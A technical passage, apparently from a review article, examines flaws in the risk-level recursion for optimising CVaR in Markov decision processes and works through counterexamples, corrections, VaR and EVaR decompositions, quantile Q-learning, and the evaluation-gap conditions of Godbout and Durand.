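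Hau and colleagues note that the Bayesian extension came without a proof. The counterexamples apply to it directly, because an ordinary MDP is a Bayes-adaptive one in which the agent is certain of the model. A longer search therefore brings the algorithm closer to the value of the game, which can be higher than any policy's CVaR. Rigter and colleagues report that their method significantly outperformed the baselines in experiments. That finding can still be valid, because comparing simulated returns does not require either policy to be optimal.

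### Expected value among CVaR-optimal policies

Policies with the same CVaR can have very different expected values, because CVaR depends only on the tail. In *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022) therefore look for the policy with the best expected value among those with the best CVaR.

Their method starts from the policy that the 2015 value iteration returns. When a run enters a state to which the adversary gave no weight, the risk level there is 0, and the original policy switches to worst-case control. This is needlessly cautious, since such a run is not supposed to be in the tail. In one of their examples, with α = 0.1, a run avoids the tail with probability 0.9, and the agent then has three possible actions. One risks a cost of 20. The other two never cost more than 10, which is the VaR, so both preserve the CVaR, but worst-case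 control picks the one with the worse average. The new method instead maximises the expected value from that point on, using only actions after which the agent can still guarantee a total no worse than the VaR. It checks this by adding the worst possible remaining cost to the cost so far.

For the first stage, Rigter and colleagues cite Chow and colleagues for the claim that the value of the game equals the optimal CVaR. They explain that y tracks how far the adversary has changed the probability of a run, so that the adversary's options match those in the dual formula. This is correct for a fixed policy but not for one that reacts to y, so the counterexample refutes the claim that the result has the optimal CVaR.

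The argument for switching policies survives, and in a more general form than Rigter and colleagues needed. In rewards, let v be the VaR of any starting policy π, and let π′ be a policy that departs from π only where it can guarantee a total of at least v. Runs that switch have no shortfall below v, and the others are unchanged, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z^{\pi'}]\ \ge\ v-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v-Z^{\pi'})_+\big]\ \ge\ v-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v-Z^{\pi})_+\big]\ =\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z^{\pi}].$$

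Switching thus never lowers the CVaR when such a guarantee is available, whether or not π is optimal. Rigter and colleagues prove that one is available whenever the adversary gives a run no weight, but their proof assumes that the adversary's weights are the worst ones for π. This assumption can fail where the recursion overstates the value.

Their experiments did measure the CVaR of the finished policies, over 20,000 simulated runs for each. One problem was to stock a shop for ten periods under uncertain demand. Another was to drive across Los Angeles, with journey times based on data from 263 traffic sensors and some added noise to represent rare jams. The results for α = 0.02, with the inventory costs converted to profits, were:

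| Policy | Profit, worst 2% | Profit, average | Minutes, worst 2% | Minutes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 value iteration | 13.5 | 113.8 | 210 | 167 |
| With switching | 13.1 | 149.6 | 211 | 164 |
| Expected value only | −16.4 | 164.4 | 316 | 120 |

The differences in the worst 2% between the first two rows are within sampling error. Switching raised the average profit by 31% and kept the protection against losses, but in Los Angeles it saved only three minutes. Both risk-averse policies cut the average time of the worst journeys by about a third but made the average journey over 40 minutes longer.

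These figures do not depend on the refuted theorem, but they cannot confirm Rigter and colleagues' statement that the policies achieve the optimal CVaR, because both risk-averse policies start from the same recursion and would share its error. A running-total solution would have been an independent check, and it was feasible because their program already tabulated the accumulated cost at 100 points for its second stage.

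### A proof of optimality and its correction

*CVaR Optimization for MDPs* (Ding and Feinberg, 2022) points out that the agent has less information in the real problem than in the game. The adversary sets the risk level in the game, but the agent in an MDP has no adversary to observe and knows the level only at the start. The paper calls a policy "autonomous" if it depends only on what the agent can see, and states that some autonomous policy attains the value in the table. *Sequential Optimization of CVaR*, a longer paper by Ding and Feinberg (2022), gives the proof and extends the claim to sums of an expected value and a CVaR.

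The proof starts from the correct inequality that an agent who knows the risk levels does at least as well as one who does not. To show that the two do equally well, Ding and Feinberg hold the adversary's optimal strategy fixed. The agent can then work out every later risk level from the history. This yields a real policy that does as well as the game policy against that adversary. But the static CVaR of a real policy is its result against the worst adversary for that policy, which may not be the one held fixed.

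In the two-state example at α = 0.5, both actions in s1 are worth 4 against the adversary's optimal strategy. But when each action is evaluated against the adversary that is worst for it, the safe action is worth 0 and the gamble is worth −14. Hau and colleagues describe this as implicitly assuming a saddle point, whereas Chow and colleagues had assumed one explicitly.

Ding and Feinberg's algorithm for following the policy resembles the running-total method, but it tracks the slope of y·V instead of the level y. After each transition, it updates the slope by the same rule as the remaining target, finds the level at which y·V has that slope in the new state, and takes an action that the table lists as best at that level. In the three-action example at α = 0.5, the tracked slope is 200. In s1, the slope of y·V rises from 0 to 600 at level 0.5, so the algorithm selects that level. The large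 gamble a1 and the safe action a2 tie there, and the algorithm picks one of them, whereas Stanko and Macek's heuristic, with the same target of 200, compares the shortfalls of all three actions and so finds a3.

Both papers are theoretical and include no simulation that could have contradicted the theorem. One part of the work that remains useful is Ding and Feinberg's exact construction of y·V for a finite horizon, which lists the slopes and corners of its linear pieces instead of interpolating on a grid. The resulting value is still only a bound on the best static CVaR, but it contains no interpolation error.

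Feinberg and Ding have since accepted the correction. In their 2025 abstract, *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs and Uncertainty Quantifications for Robust MDPs*, they acknowledge that the 2015 calculations lead to lower bounds on the minimal static CVaR of costs. They also describe the 2015 model as still "broadly used" to calculate optimal CVaR values, two years after the counterexample. The longer paper, revised and retitled in March 2026, includes the same acknowledgment.

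Feinberg and Ding propose to keep the recursion and change the objective. They introduce a new risk measure, dynamically augmented CVaR (DCVaR), defined so that its optimal value is the one the recursion computes. They argue that DCVaR is more natural than static CVaR because it is time consistent. Their earlier algorithm finds optimal policies for it. They compare DCVaR to a nested CVaR in which the risk level can change with the gains and losses so far.

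This restores an exact theorem, but for DCVaR instead of static CVaR. In the two-state example at α = 0.5, the best DCVaR is 4, while the worst half of runs averages at most 0 under any policy.

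## Which other risk measures can be split by risk level

Feinberg and Ding invented a new risk measure to fit the recursion. Hau and colleagues showed that a similar recursion is exact for VaR, a much older measure. In the VaR recursion, the agent chooses both the actions and the risk levels, whereas an adversary sets the risk levels for CVaR.

### The decomposition of VaR

Hau and colleagues use the upper quantile, which is the highest target that the return misses with probability at most α:

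$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[Z]=\sup\{z:\ \mathbb{P}[Z<z]\le\alpha\}.$$

Let p_s again be the probability that the next state is s. For a fixed policy, their theorem states that

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[Z]=\max_{y}\ \min_{s}\ \mathrm{VaR}_{y_s}[Z\mid s],\qquad 0\le y_s\le 1,\quad \sum_s p_s\,y_s\le\alpha .$$

Here α is an allowance for missing the target, and y_s is the fraction of runs through s that may miss it. The agent divides the allowance among the states so that the worst state's VaR is as high as possible. (In the paper, weights ζ_s = p_s y_s/α take the place of the levels, as in the CVaR theorem.)

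The proof uses only the definition of VaR. The probability of missing a target z is the sum over states of p_s P[Z < z | s]. This sum is at most α exactly when some levels y_s satisfy the constraint and each y_s is at least P[Z < z | s], since each level can be set equal to that probability. The condition P[Z < z | s] ≤ y_s holds exactly when z is no higher than the VaR at level y_s in state s. A target is therefore achievable under given levels if it is no higher than the smallest of these VaRs, and the best target is found by maximizing this smallest VaR over the levels that satisfy the constraint.

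At level 1, every target is allowed, so the state's VaR is infinite and doesn't affect the minimum. This means the agent disregards its return from that state.

In the two-state example, the gamble in s1 has a VaR of −50 at levels below 0.4 and 100 from 0.4 upwards. The safe action has a VaR of 0 and s2 has a VaR of 10, at every level below 1. With α = 0.3, the two levels may add up to 0.6:

| Level in s1 | Level in s2 | Gamble | Safe action | Larger of the two |
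|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Highest value | | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The gamble's VaR is 10, because only 20% of runs end below that, and the safe action's VaR is 0. Choosing the better action in each row and then the best row gives 10, which the gamble achieves. In the corresponding CVaR table, the last step was to take the lowest entry, and the result, 4, was not the CVaR of either action.

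### Choosing the policy

The same steps work for any number of states and actions:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_\pi \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[Z^\pi]&=\max_\pi\max_y\min_s \mathrm{VaR}_{y_s}[Z^\pi\mid s]\\&=\max_y\max_\pi\min_s \mathrm{VaR}_{y_s}[Z^\pi\mid s]\\&=\max_y\min_s\max_\pi \mathrm{VaR}_{y_s}[Z^\pi\mid s].\end{aligned}$$

The second line swaps two maximisations, which is always valid. The same kind of swap makes the running-total method exact. The third line swaps a maximum and a minimum, which is valid here because the minimum runs over states and the agent can choose a separate action in each state. Raising the VaR in one state does not lower it in another, so the agent can optimise each state separately.

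Randomising between policies does not help, because if a mixture misses a target with probability at most α, at least one policy in the mixture also misses it with probability at most α.

For longer horizons, let V_t(s,y) be the best VaR at level y of the rewards still to come. At the end, V_T(s,y) is 0 for y below 1 and infinite for y = 1. Before that, without discounting,

$$V_t(s,y)=\max_a\ \max_{y'}\ \min_{s'}\Big[r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}\big(s',y'_{s'}\big)\Big],\qquad \sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,y'_{s'}\le y .$$

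The agent follows the resulting policy by switching, after each transition, to the level it planned for the new state. This policy achieves the value in the table. Suppose the return from each s′ falls below V_{t+1}(s′,y′) in at most a fraction y′ of runs. Then the return from s falls below V_t(s,y) in at most the average of these fractions, which is no more than y.

Under VaR, the levels can also distinguish histories that they don't distinguish under CVaR. In the earlier variation, the agent loses 100 on the way to s1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.05, the best plan gambles after the loss and plays safe without it, which gives a VaR of 0. After the loss, the level in s1 must be at least 0.4, which uses 0.04 of the 0.05 allowance. This leaves at most 0.01 for the runs that enter s1 without the loss, which have probability 0.4, so their level is at most 0.025. The agent can therefore tell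 the two cases apart by their levels, whereas in the CVaR version at α = 0.7 the level was 1 in both.

### The quantile MDP and its correction

The recursion closely follows an earlier one in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* by Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017; final version 2022). They designed their method for users who care about a particular quantile, such as a doctor who wants a treatment plan that achieves some benefit with 90% probability, and tested it on the decision of when to start HIV treatment.

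They also gave a fast way to divide the allowance. It starts with every level at 0 and repeatedly raises the level of the state with the lowest value. In the two-state example, s1 starts with a value of 0 and s2 with a value of 10. Raising the level in s1 to 0.4 uses 0.2 of the allowance and increases its value to 100, so s2 now has the lowest value. The only way to improve further is to raise the level in s2 to 1, which ignores its outcomes entirely and uses another 0.5. The best VaR is 0 for α below 0.2, 10 from 0.2 to 0.7, and 100 from 0.7 upwards.

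One pass of the procedure gives the answer for every α. If rewards are integers between −R and R, the work for S states, A actions and T time steps is of order AST · max(RT, S). With arbitrary rewards, the number of steps in the value function can grow exponentially with the horizon. For that case, Li and colleagues suggest rounding the rewards or storing the function at, say, 10,000 evenly spaced levels.

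Li and colleagues' theorem needs a correction. They set out to maximise the lower quantile, but Hau and colleagues showed that the recursion computes the upper one.

A fair coin that pays 0 for tails and 1 for heads shows the difference. Any number from 0 to 1 is a median of this payoff, so at α = 0.5 the lower quantile is 0 and the upper quantile is 1. Suppose tails and heads are two states. Li and colleagues allow the average level to equal α, so the agent can set the level to 1 for tails and 0 for heads. This removes tails from the minimum, and the formula gives 1. For the lower quantile, Hau and colleagues require the average level to be strictly less than α. The level for tails must then be below 1, so tails stays in the minimum and the formula correctly gives 0.

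The choice of quantile can change which action looks best. In the two-state example at α = 0.5, both actions have an upper quantile of 10, but the lower quantile is 10 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action. The gamble is therefore better for someone maximizing the lower quantile, while the original recursion rates the actions equally.

### A "CVaR" that averages the best outcomes

Li and colleagues also extended their method to an objective they call CVaR:

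$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[Z]+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[Z])_+\big].$$

If Z is a cost, this is the average of the worst outcomes, but Li and colleagues maximise it for rewards, so it averages the best fraction 1 − α of runs. In the two-state example at α = 0.5, it is 64 for the gamble and 10 for the safe action, while the static CVaRs of the two actions are −14 and 0. Used this way, it is not a coherent risk measure, because diversifying can lower it.

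In the technical report of April 2023, Hau and colleagues wrote that their counterexample probably refuted this theorem too. In the conference version, they dropped that claim and did not judge whether the theorem is correct, because it concerns a different measure. An exact risk-level recursion exists for the average of the best runs. The dual formula for this average is a maximum over reweightings, so the weights and the policy are both chosen by maximising.

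### Entropic value-at-risk

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, has a dual formula like that of CVaR but limits the adversary differently. CVaR caps the factor by which the adversary may multiply each probability. EVaR limits the total change, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new probabilities ξ and the original ones q:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\min_\xi\Big\{\sum_i\xi_i x_i\;:\;\sum_i\xi_i\log\frac{\xi_i}{q_i}\le-\log\alpha\Big\}.$$

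EVaR also runs from the average at α = 1 to the worst case as α approaches 0. It is never higher than CVaR at the same α, because the EVaR adversary can make any change the CVaR adversary can. If no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/α, the KL divergence cannot exceed −log α.

Ni and Lai (2022), in *EVaR Optimization for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argued that EVaR suits machine learning better, since KL divergence is the more common way to measure the distance between distributions there. They adapted the 2015 value iteration to it, using the decomposition

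$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha[Z]\overset{?}{=}\min_\xi\sum_s\xi_s\,\mathrm{EVaR}_{\alpha\xi_s/p_s}[Z\mid s],$$

where the weights must satisfy the KL limit. The levels αξ_s/p_s follow the same rule as for CVaR. Hau and colleagues proved that the equation is wrong even for a fixed policy.

Their example has two equally likely states, with a reward of 1 in s1 and 0 in s2, and α = 0.75. There is no choice and no further randomness, so the EVaR is 1 in s1 and 0 in s2 at any level. The weighted sum is therefore the weight on s1, which the adversary minimizes. A risk level cannot exceed 1, so the weight on s2 is at most 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and the formula gives 1/3, which is the CVaR. The true EVaR is about 0.14, because the KL limit alone lets the adversary put a weight of 0.86 on s2.

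The correct decomposition follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. The total divergence is the divergence between the state probabilities plus the average divergence within the states, using the new weights. The adversary can split its budget of −log α between these two uses in any way. If y_s is the level in state s, the divergence within that state may be up to −log y_s, and

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\inf_{\xi,\,y}\sum_s\xi_s\,\mathrm{EVaR}_{y_s}[Z\mid s],\qquad \sum_s\xi_s\Big(\log\frac{\xi_s}{p_s}-\log y_s\Big)\le-\log\alpha ,$$

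with every y_s above 0 and at most 1. Ni and Lai's levels satisfy this constraint, but they are only one of the permitted choices. Their formula minimises over a smaller set, so it can overstate the EVaR but never understate it. In the example, it wastes most of the budget in s1, where there is nothing to change:

| | Weight on s2 | Budget used between states | Budget assigned within states | Value |
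|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and Lai | 0.67 | 0.057 | 0.231 | 0.333 |
| Correct | 0.86 | 0.288 | 0 | 0.140 |

Hau and colleagues note that even the correct version fails when the agent optimises. The adversary still minimises over weights and levels, so an agent that can choose its action for each level again has the advantage of moving second.

The two-state example confirms this at α = 0.5. The safe action has the best EVaR, which is 0 because the budget of log 2 is just enough to put all the weight on s1. In a recursion based on the correct decomposition, putting all the weight on s1 would leave the level there at 1, and the agent would gamble for an average of 40. The adversary therefore has to use some of its budget to keep the level below about 0.87, where the agent still plays safe. With the rest, it can put a weight of only about 0.97 on s1, so the recursion gives 0.3 instead of 0.

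EVaR is nevertheless easier to optimise than CVaR by another route. It also has a primal formula,

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha[Z]=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta Z}\big]+\frac{\log\alpha}{\beta}\Big\},$$

whose first term is the entropic risk measure. For a fixed β, ordinary backward recursion finds the policy with the best entropic risk. The search over β is a maximisation, so it commutes with the search over policies. *RASR* (2022) uses this to show that some deterministic Markov policy is optimal for EVaR. Lin Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, turn it into an algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as one likes in polynomial time. By contrast, as *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) points out, static VaR and CVaR require policies that depend on the history.

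*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Coherent Risk Measures* (Ni, 2025) still uses value iteration for EVaR and reports that it converges. Convergence alone does not show that the limit is the best EVaR, as the 2015 algorithm for CVaR illustrates.

### Learning VaR-optimal policies from samples

The VaR recursion needs the transition probabilities to divide the allowance. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, removed this requirement by rewriting the update as

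$$Q(s,y,a)=\mathrm{VaR}_y\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',U,a')\Big],$$

where U is a level drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. Drawing a random level turns the values stored for s′ into a distribution, much as Stanko and Macek did for CVaR. The y-quantile of the mixture over next states is then exactly what the best division of the allowance would give, by the decomposition theorem.

An agent can estimate a y-quantile from samples. After each transition, it compares its current estimate with the outcomes for all the levels stored in the next state. Each outcome above the estimate raises it in proportion to y, and each one below lowers it in proportion to 1 − y. The increases and decreases balance when a fraction y of outcomes lies below the estimate.

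A quantile may not be unique, so the estimates could move between several solutions. To prevent this, Hau and colleagues smooth the update slightly. They prove that the smoothed update converges to a unique solution with probability 1, given suitable step sizes and enough visits to every combination of time, state, level and action. In their tests, the learned values approached those of the dynamic program at every degree of smoothing they tried, including none.

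The stored levels still form a grid, but for VaR the rounding can be made conservative. Rounding levels down gives a table that never overstates the best VaR, and the policy based on it does at least as well as the table's value. Rounding up gives an upper bound, so the gap between the two tables limits how much a finer grid could gain.

Hau and colleagues tested the dynamic program on seven small problems with α = 0.25, 4,096 levels and 10,000 simulated runs per policy. The alternatives included policies for the average, nested VaR, EVaR and the 2015 CVaR recursion:

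| Problem | Lower bound | VaR policy | Upper bound | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walk | −9.11 | −9.11 | −9.11 | −9.20 |
| Inventory 1 | 236.88 | 237.05 | 237.19 | 234.98 |
| Inventory 2 | 967.60 | 968.31 | 970.08 | 957.45 |
| Machine replacement | −2.85 | −2.84 | −2.79 | −2.95 |
| Gambler's ruin | 4.78 | 4.78 | 4.78 | 3.14 |

In the other two problems, several alternatives matched the VaR policy. Most alternatives are designed for other objectives, so their lower quantiles do not count against them. The bounds are better evidence, because they show the VaR policy is within about 0.3% of the optimum in both inventory problems.

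One alternative from distributional reinforcement learning targets the same quantile. It learns the whole distribution of returns but does not choose a separate best action at each level. It scored −18.21 on machine replacement, against −2.84 for the VaR policy.

Hau and colleagues describe their 2024 algorithm as the first model-free method that provably optimises VaR. They leave infinite horizons with continuous states or actions to future work. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites their algorithm as the model-free method for finding VaR-optimal policies.

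### Why the best VaR at every level does not give the best CVaR

CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels up to α, and the VaR recursion finds the best VaR at every level. It may therefore seem that averaging these values would solve the CVaR problem. But the result is only an upper bound:

$$\max_\pi\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha\mathrm{VaR}_\beta[Z^\pi]\,d\beta\ \le\ \frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha\max_\pi\mathrm{VaR}_\beta[Z^\pi]\,d\beta .$$

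On the left, one policy has to serve for all levels. On the right, a different policy can be best at each level, as in the two-state example:

| Level | Gamble | Safe action | Best VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average up to 0.5 | −14 | 0 | 6 |

The safe action avoids the loss of 50 at the lowest levels, and the gamble does better above 0.2. No policy does both, so the best CVaR is 0, but averaging the best VaRs gives 6. This estimate is even further off than the 4 from the 2015 recursion, which evaluates an action at a given level over its whole tail up to that level and so includes the gamble's losses. The VaR table uses only a single quantile at each level, so it can leave those losses out. In the three-action example at α = 0.5, averaging the best VaRs gives 150, while the 2015 recursion gives 100 and the best policy achieves 50.

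The VaR-optimal policy for α also cannot replace the CVaR-optimal one. At α = 0.3, the gamble has a better VaR than the safe action (10 against 0) but a worse CVaR (−30 against 0).

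## The 2025 explanation: when the recursion misjudges its own policy

The 2023 counterexample concerned the search for the best policy. Hau and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the error because the recursion is exact when it evaluates a fixed policy. Godbout and Durand found that the recursion can also evaluate a fixed policy incorrectly.

The two findings are compatible because the decomposition theorem covers only policies whose actions do not depend on the adversary's weights. It does not cover risk-dependent policies, because the weights change the risk level and the level determines the action.

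### The evaluation gap

Let π(s,y) be the action that a risk-dependent policy takes in state s at level y. The recursion for this policy is the 2015 update without the maximum. Leaving out discounting,

$$v^\pi_t(s,y)=\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\Big[r(s,a,s')+v^\pi_{t+1}\big(s',y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big],\qquad a=\pi(s,y),$$

with the same constraints on the multipliers ξ as before. For a given starting level α, the minimising multipliers determine the agent's later levels and so its action after every history. Its return, written Z^{π,α}, therefore has a definite static CVaR. Godbout and Durand define the evaluation gap as the recursion's value minus that CVaR:

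$$v^\pi(s_0,\alpha)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[Z^{\pi,\alpha}\big].$$

The 2025 paper measures this error on the three-action example, in which s1 offers a large gamble a1, a safe action a2 and a moderate gamble a3, while s2 pays 200. At α = 0.5, value iteration gives a policy that plays a2 in s1 at levels up to 0.5 and a1 at higher levels. The recursion assigns this policy a value of 100. The minimising adversary leaves the probabilities of s1 and s2 unchanged, so the level in s1 stays at 0.5 and the agent always plays a2 there. The worst half of its runs then returns 0, so the recursion overstates the policy's CVaR by 100.

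Against an agent that always plays a2, the adversary should put all the weight on s1. But in the recursion this raises the level at s1 to 1, where the policy switches to a1, which is worth 300 on average. The recursion therefore never considers a2 with all the weight on s1. This happens because the level is both the agent's memory, which determines the action, and the record of how much of the adversary's budget is left. The adversary can't use its budget without changing the agent's memory.

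Other policies on the same example have no gap. Godbout and Durand give one that plays a2 below 0.5 and a3 from 0.5 upwards, and it is easy to add more:

| Rule in s1 | Recursion's value at α = 0.5 | True CVaR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 up to 0.5, a1 above | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| a2 below 0.5, a3 from 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| a2 below 0.5, a3 at 0.5, a1 above | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| a2 at every level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
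| a3 at every level | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Value iteration maximises the number in the second column, so a large gap makes a policy more likely to be selected. Three of the rules are optimal for α = 0.5 and have the correct value of 50, but value iteration selects a rule whose value of 100 is entirely error. One of those three differs from the rule in the first row at only one level.

### From single steps to whole runs

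There are two ways to describe what the adversary does. In the recursion it picks multipliers step by step, one set for each state and level. In the dual formula for static CVaR, it picks one multiplier for each complete run. Godbout and Durand connect the two by multiplying along the run. If H is a run through the states S₀, S₁, …, S_T and Y_t is the level at step t, the whole-run multiplier is

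$$\mu(H)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\xi(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,Y_t),\qquad Y_0=\alpha,\quad Y_{t+1}=Y_t\,\xi(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,Y_t).$$

The final level Y_T is therefore α times μ(H).

Multipliers built in this way satisfy both constraints of the dual formula. At each step the multiplier is at most 1 divided by the current level, so no level exceeds 1. The final level, αμ(H), is therefore at most 1, so μ(H) is at most 1/α. The whole-run multipliers also average to 1, as the second constraint requires. The multipliers for the last transition average to 1 whatever came before, so that step drops out of the average, and the same argument removes each earlier step in turn.

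Expanding the recursion in the same way shows that its value is the expected return when each run's probability is multiplied by μ(H). The recursion's value is thus the result of one permitted reweighting of the policy's runs. The static CVaR is the lowest result over all permitted reweightings, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[Z^{\pi,\alpha}\big]\ \le\ v^\pi(s_0,\alpha).$$

The evaluation gap is never negative, so the recursion can overstate a policy's CVaR but cannot understate it. In the example, every step multiplier is 1, so every run has a multiplier of 1 and the expected return is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100. The worst whole-run reweighting gives a multiplier of 2 to the run through s1 and 0 to the run through s2. No step multipliers can produce that reweighting while the agent plays a2.

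Godbout and Durand state the correspondence for any step-by-step reweighting, but it fails for some of them. Suppose the adversary puts all the weight on s1 at the first step. The recursion then evaluates a1 and returns 300, but the agent's actual runs contain a2, and weighting them in the same way gives 0. The correspondence holds only if the levels produced by the reweighting lead to the actions the agent actually takes. The minimising reweighting meets this condition because the agent updates its level with that reweighting's multipliers. The inequality uses only the minimising reweighting, so it still holds.

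### Three conditions for a correct value

The gap is zero when step multipliers can reproduce a worst reweighting of whole runs. To test this, Godbout and Durand try to assign a risk level Y(h) to every partial history h that the policy can produce. Let μ* be a whole-run reweighting that attains the policy's static CVaR. The levels must meet three conditions, which they call risk-assignment consistency constraints:

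- Risk propagation: the level is α at the start and αμ*(H) at the end of each run H.
- The per-step weight condition: the average of the next levels, using the true transition probabilities, equals the current level.
- Action consistency: after every history h ending in state s, the action π(s,Y(h)) is the one the agent actually takes there.

Their theorem says that the evaluation gap is zero if and only if some optimal μ* has levels that meet all three conditions. (There can be several optimal reweightings when different runs have the same return at the edge of the tail.)

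One direction assumes that the gap is zero. The reweighting found by the recursion, multiplied along each run, then attains the static CVaR, so it is an optimal μ*. Its levels meet the three conditions because the agent used them to choose its actions.

For the other direction, suppose that suitable levels exist. Dividing each level by the one before it gives a multiplier for each step. With these multipliers the policy takes the same actions as on its actual runs, so the expected return is the static CVaR. The recursion takes a minimum over all step multipliers, so its value is no higher than the static CVaR. By the inequality above, it is also no lower, so the two are equal.

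Godbout and Durand describe the gap as a conflict among the three conditions. Risk propagation and the per-step weight condition never conflict with each other, however. Working back from the final levels and averaging at each step always gives valid levels, and it gives only one set of them. The level after a history is the fraction of runs through it that belong to the worst α of all runs, just as in the decomposition theorem. A gap therefore arises when the policy, applied to these levels, would choose different actions from the ones that produced the runs. (Where the level is 0, the branch has no weight and the action there does not affect the value.)

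For the policy from value iteration at α = 0.5, the worst reweighting doubles the probability of the run through s1 and reduces that of the run through s2 to zero, so the final levels are 1 and 0. Only one outcome is possible after a2, so the level in s1 must also be 1. But the policy plays a2 only at levels up to 0.5. No assignment of levels can meet both requirements, so by the theorem, the recursion misjudges this policy's CVaR.

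Breaking the tie at 0.5 in favour of a1, as Hau and colleagues do, creates the opposite conflict. Of the runs through s1, only those that end in a loss then fall in the worst half of all runs. They make up a quarter of the runs through s1, so the level in s1 should be 0.25. At that level the policy would play a2.

The policy that plays a3 at levels of 0.5 and above passes the test. Its worst half contains the runs that return −100, which have probability 0.25, and half of the runs through s2. The final levels are 1 after a return of −100, 0 after a return of 400, and 0.5 for runs through s2. Each outcome of a3 has probability 0.5, so the level in s1 is 0.5, and the policy plays a3 at that level.

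The theorem also gives another proof that the recursion is exact for Markov policies. Such a policy does not depend on the risk level, so it is action-consistent at any level, and the other two conditions can always be met.

### Three actions at the same state and level

Value iteration does not give an optimal policy for every α from one computation, although Chow and colleagues had expected it to. Other algorithms cannot always find a single risk-dependent policy that is optimal for all starting levels either, because Godbout and Durand prove that such a policy, which they call uniformly optimal, does not always exist.

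Their proof uses the three-action example again. For each α, they take the best plan and work out the level in s1 from that plan's own worst runs:

| α | Best action in s1 | Runs through s1 among the worst α | Level in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a2 | Half of the runs returning 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | a3 | All the runs returning −100 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | a1 | All the runs returning −600, a third of those returning 600 | 0.5 |

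A uniformly optimal policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same level. Whichever action it takes there, it does badly for at least one α:

| Action in s1 | CVaR at α = 0.25 | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −200 | 0 | 133.3 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| a3 | −100 | 50 | 100 |

The same conflict arises at other values of α. For α below 0.375, a2 is best and the level in s1 is 2α. For α above 0.6875, a1 is best and the level is 2α − 1. So at every level from 0.375 up to 0.75, a2 is best for one α and a1 for another. At level 0.6, for example, the policy would need a2 for α = 0.3 and a1 for α = 0.8.

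One step of the proof assumes, without enough support, that an optimal policy must reach s1 at the level given by its true worst case. A policy with an evaluation gap can reach s1 at another level and still take the right action. In the two-state example at α = 0.5, one such policy plays safe at levels up to 0.6 and gambles at higher levels. The recursion brings it to s1 at level 0.6, where it plays safe, which is optimal. But the true worst case for the safe plan has level 1 in s1, where this policy would gamble.

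A direct argument shows that such policies cannot rescue uniform optimality in the three-action example. Let x be the level in s1, so that the level in s2 is 2α − x, and let C(x) be the CVaR at level x of the action that the policy takes there. The adversary chooses x to minimise the recursion's value, or equivalently α times that value, which is

$$\tfrac12\,x\,C(x)+\tfrac12\,(2\alpha-x)\,200\;=\;\tfrac12\,x\,\big[C(x)-200\big]+200\,\alpha .$$

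The starting level α affects only the constant at the end and the range of x that the adversary may use. At α = 0.5, the adversary may use any x from 0 to 1; call its choice x*. For any other α the range is smaller, so x* remains the best choice whenever it is allowed, which is for every α from x*/2 to (1 + x*)/2. The policy therefore takes the same action in s1 over a range of α that is 0.5 wide. At α = 0.5 that action must be a3, but a3 is optimal only between 0.375 and 0.6875, a range 0.3125 wide. This argument assumes that the adversary breaks ties in the same way for every α, but checking the possible ties shows that no way of breaking them helps.

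### Randomised policies, longer horizons and other kinds of memory

Godbout and Durand restrict their results to deterministic policies and a finite horizon. They exclude randomised policies to separate the risk in the environment from the risk that an agent adds by choosing actions at random.

Neither restriction matters much for the impossibility result. At each of the three values of α, exactly one action is optimal. Since CVaR is convex in mixtures, mixing in a worse action strictly lowers it, so randomizing at level 0.5 cannot be optimal for all three values of α, which each require a different action with certainty. As with the 2023 result, the example also works with an infinite horizon. Letting the policy depend on the step number makes no difference, because the agent can be in s1 at only one step. The proof of the exact conditions for a zero gap does rely on a finite horizon, because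 Godbout and Durand work backwards through a finite number of steps.

The result depends on what the agent remembers. If it remembered its starting α, it could use a separate rule for each one, but this means storing many policies. The remaining target from the running-total method works better. In the three-action example, the best targets for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 0, 200 and 600. Comparing average shortfalls in s1 gives a single rule for all three. The agent plays a2 if the remaining target is below 100, a3 if it is between 100 and 400, and a1 if it is above 400. The target separates three situations that look identical to an agent that knows only its risk level.

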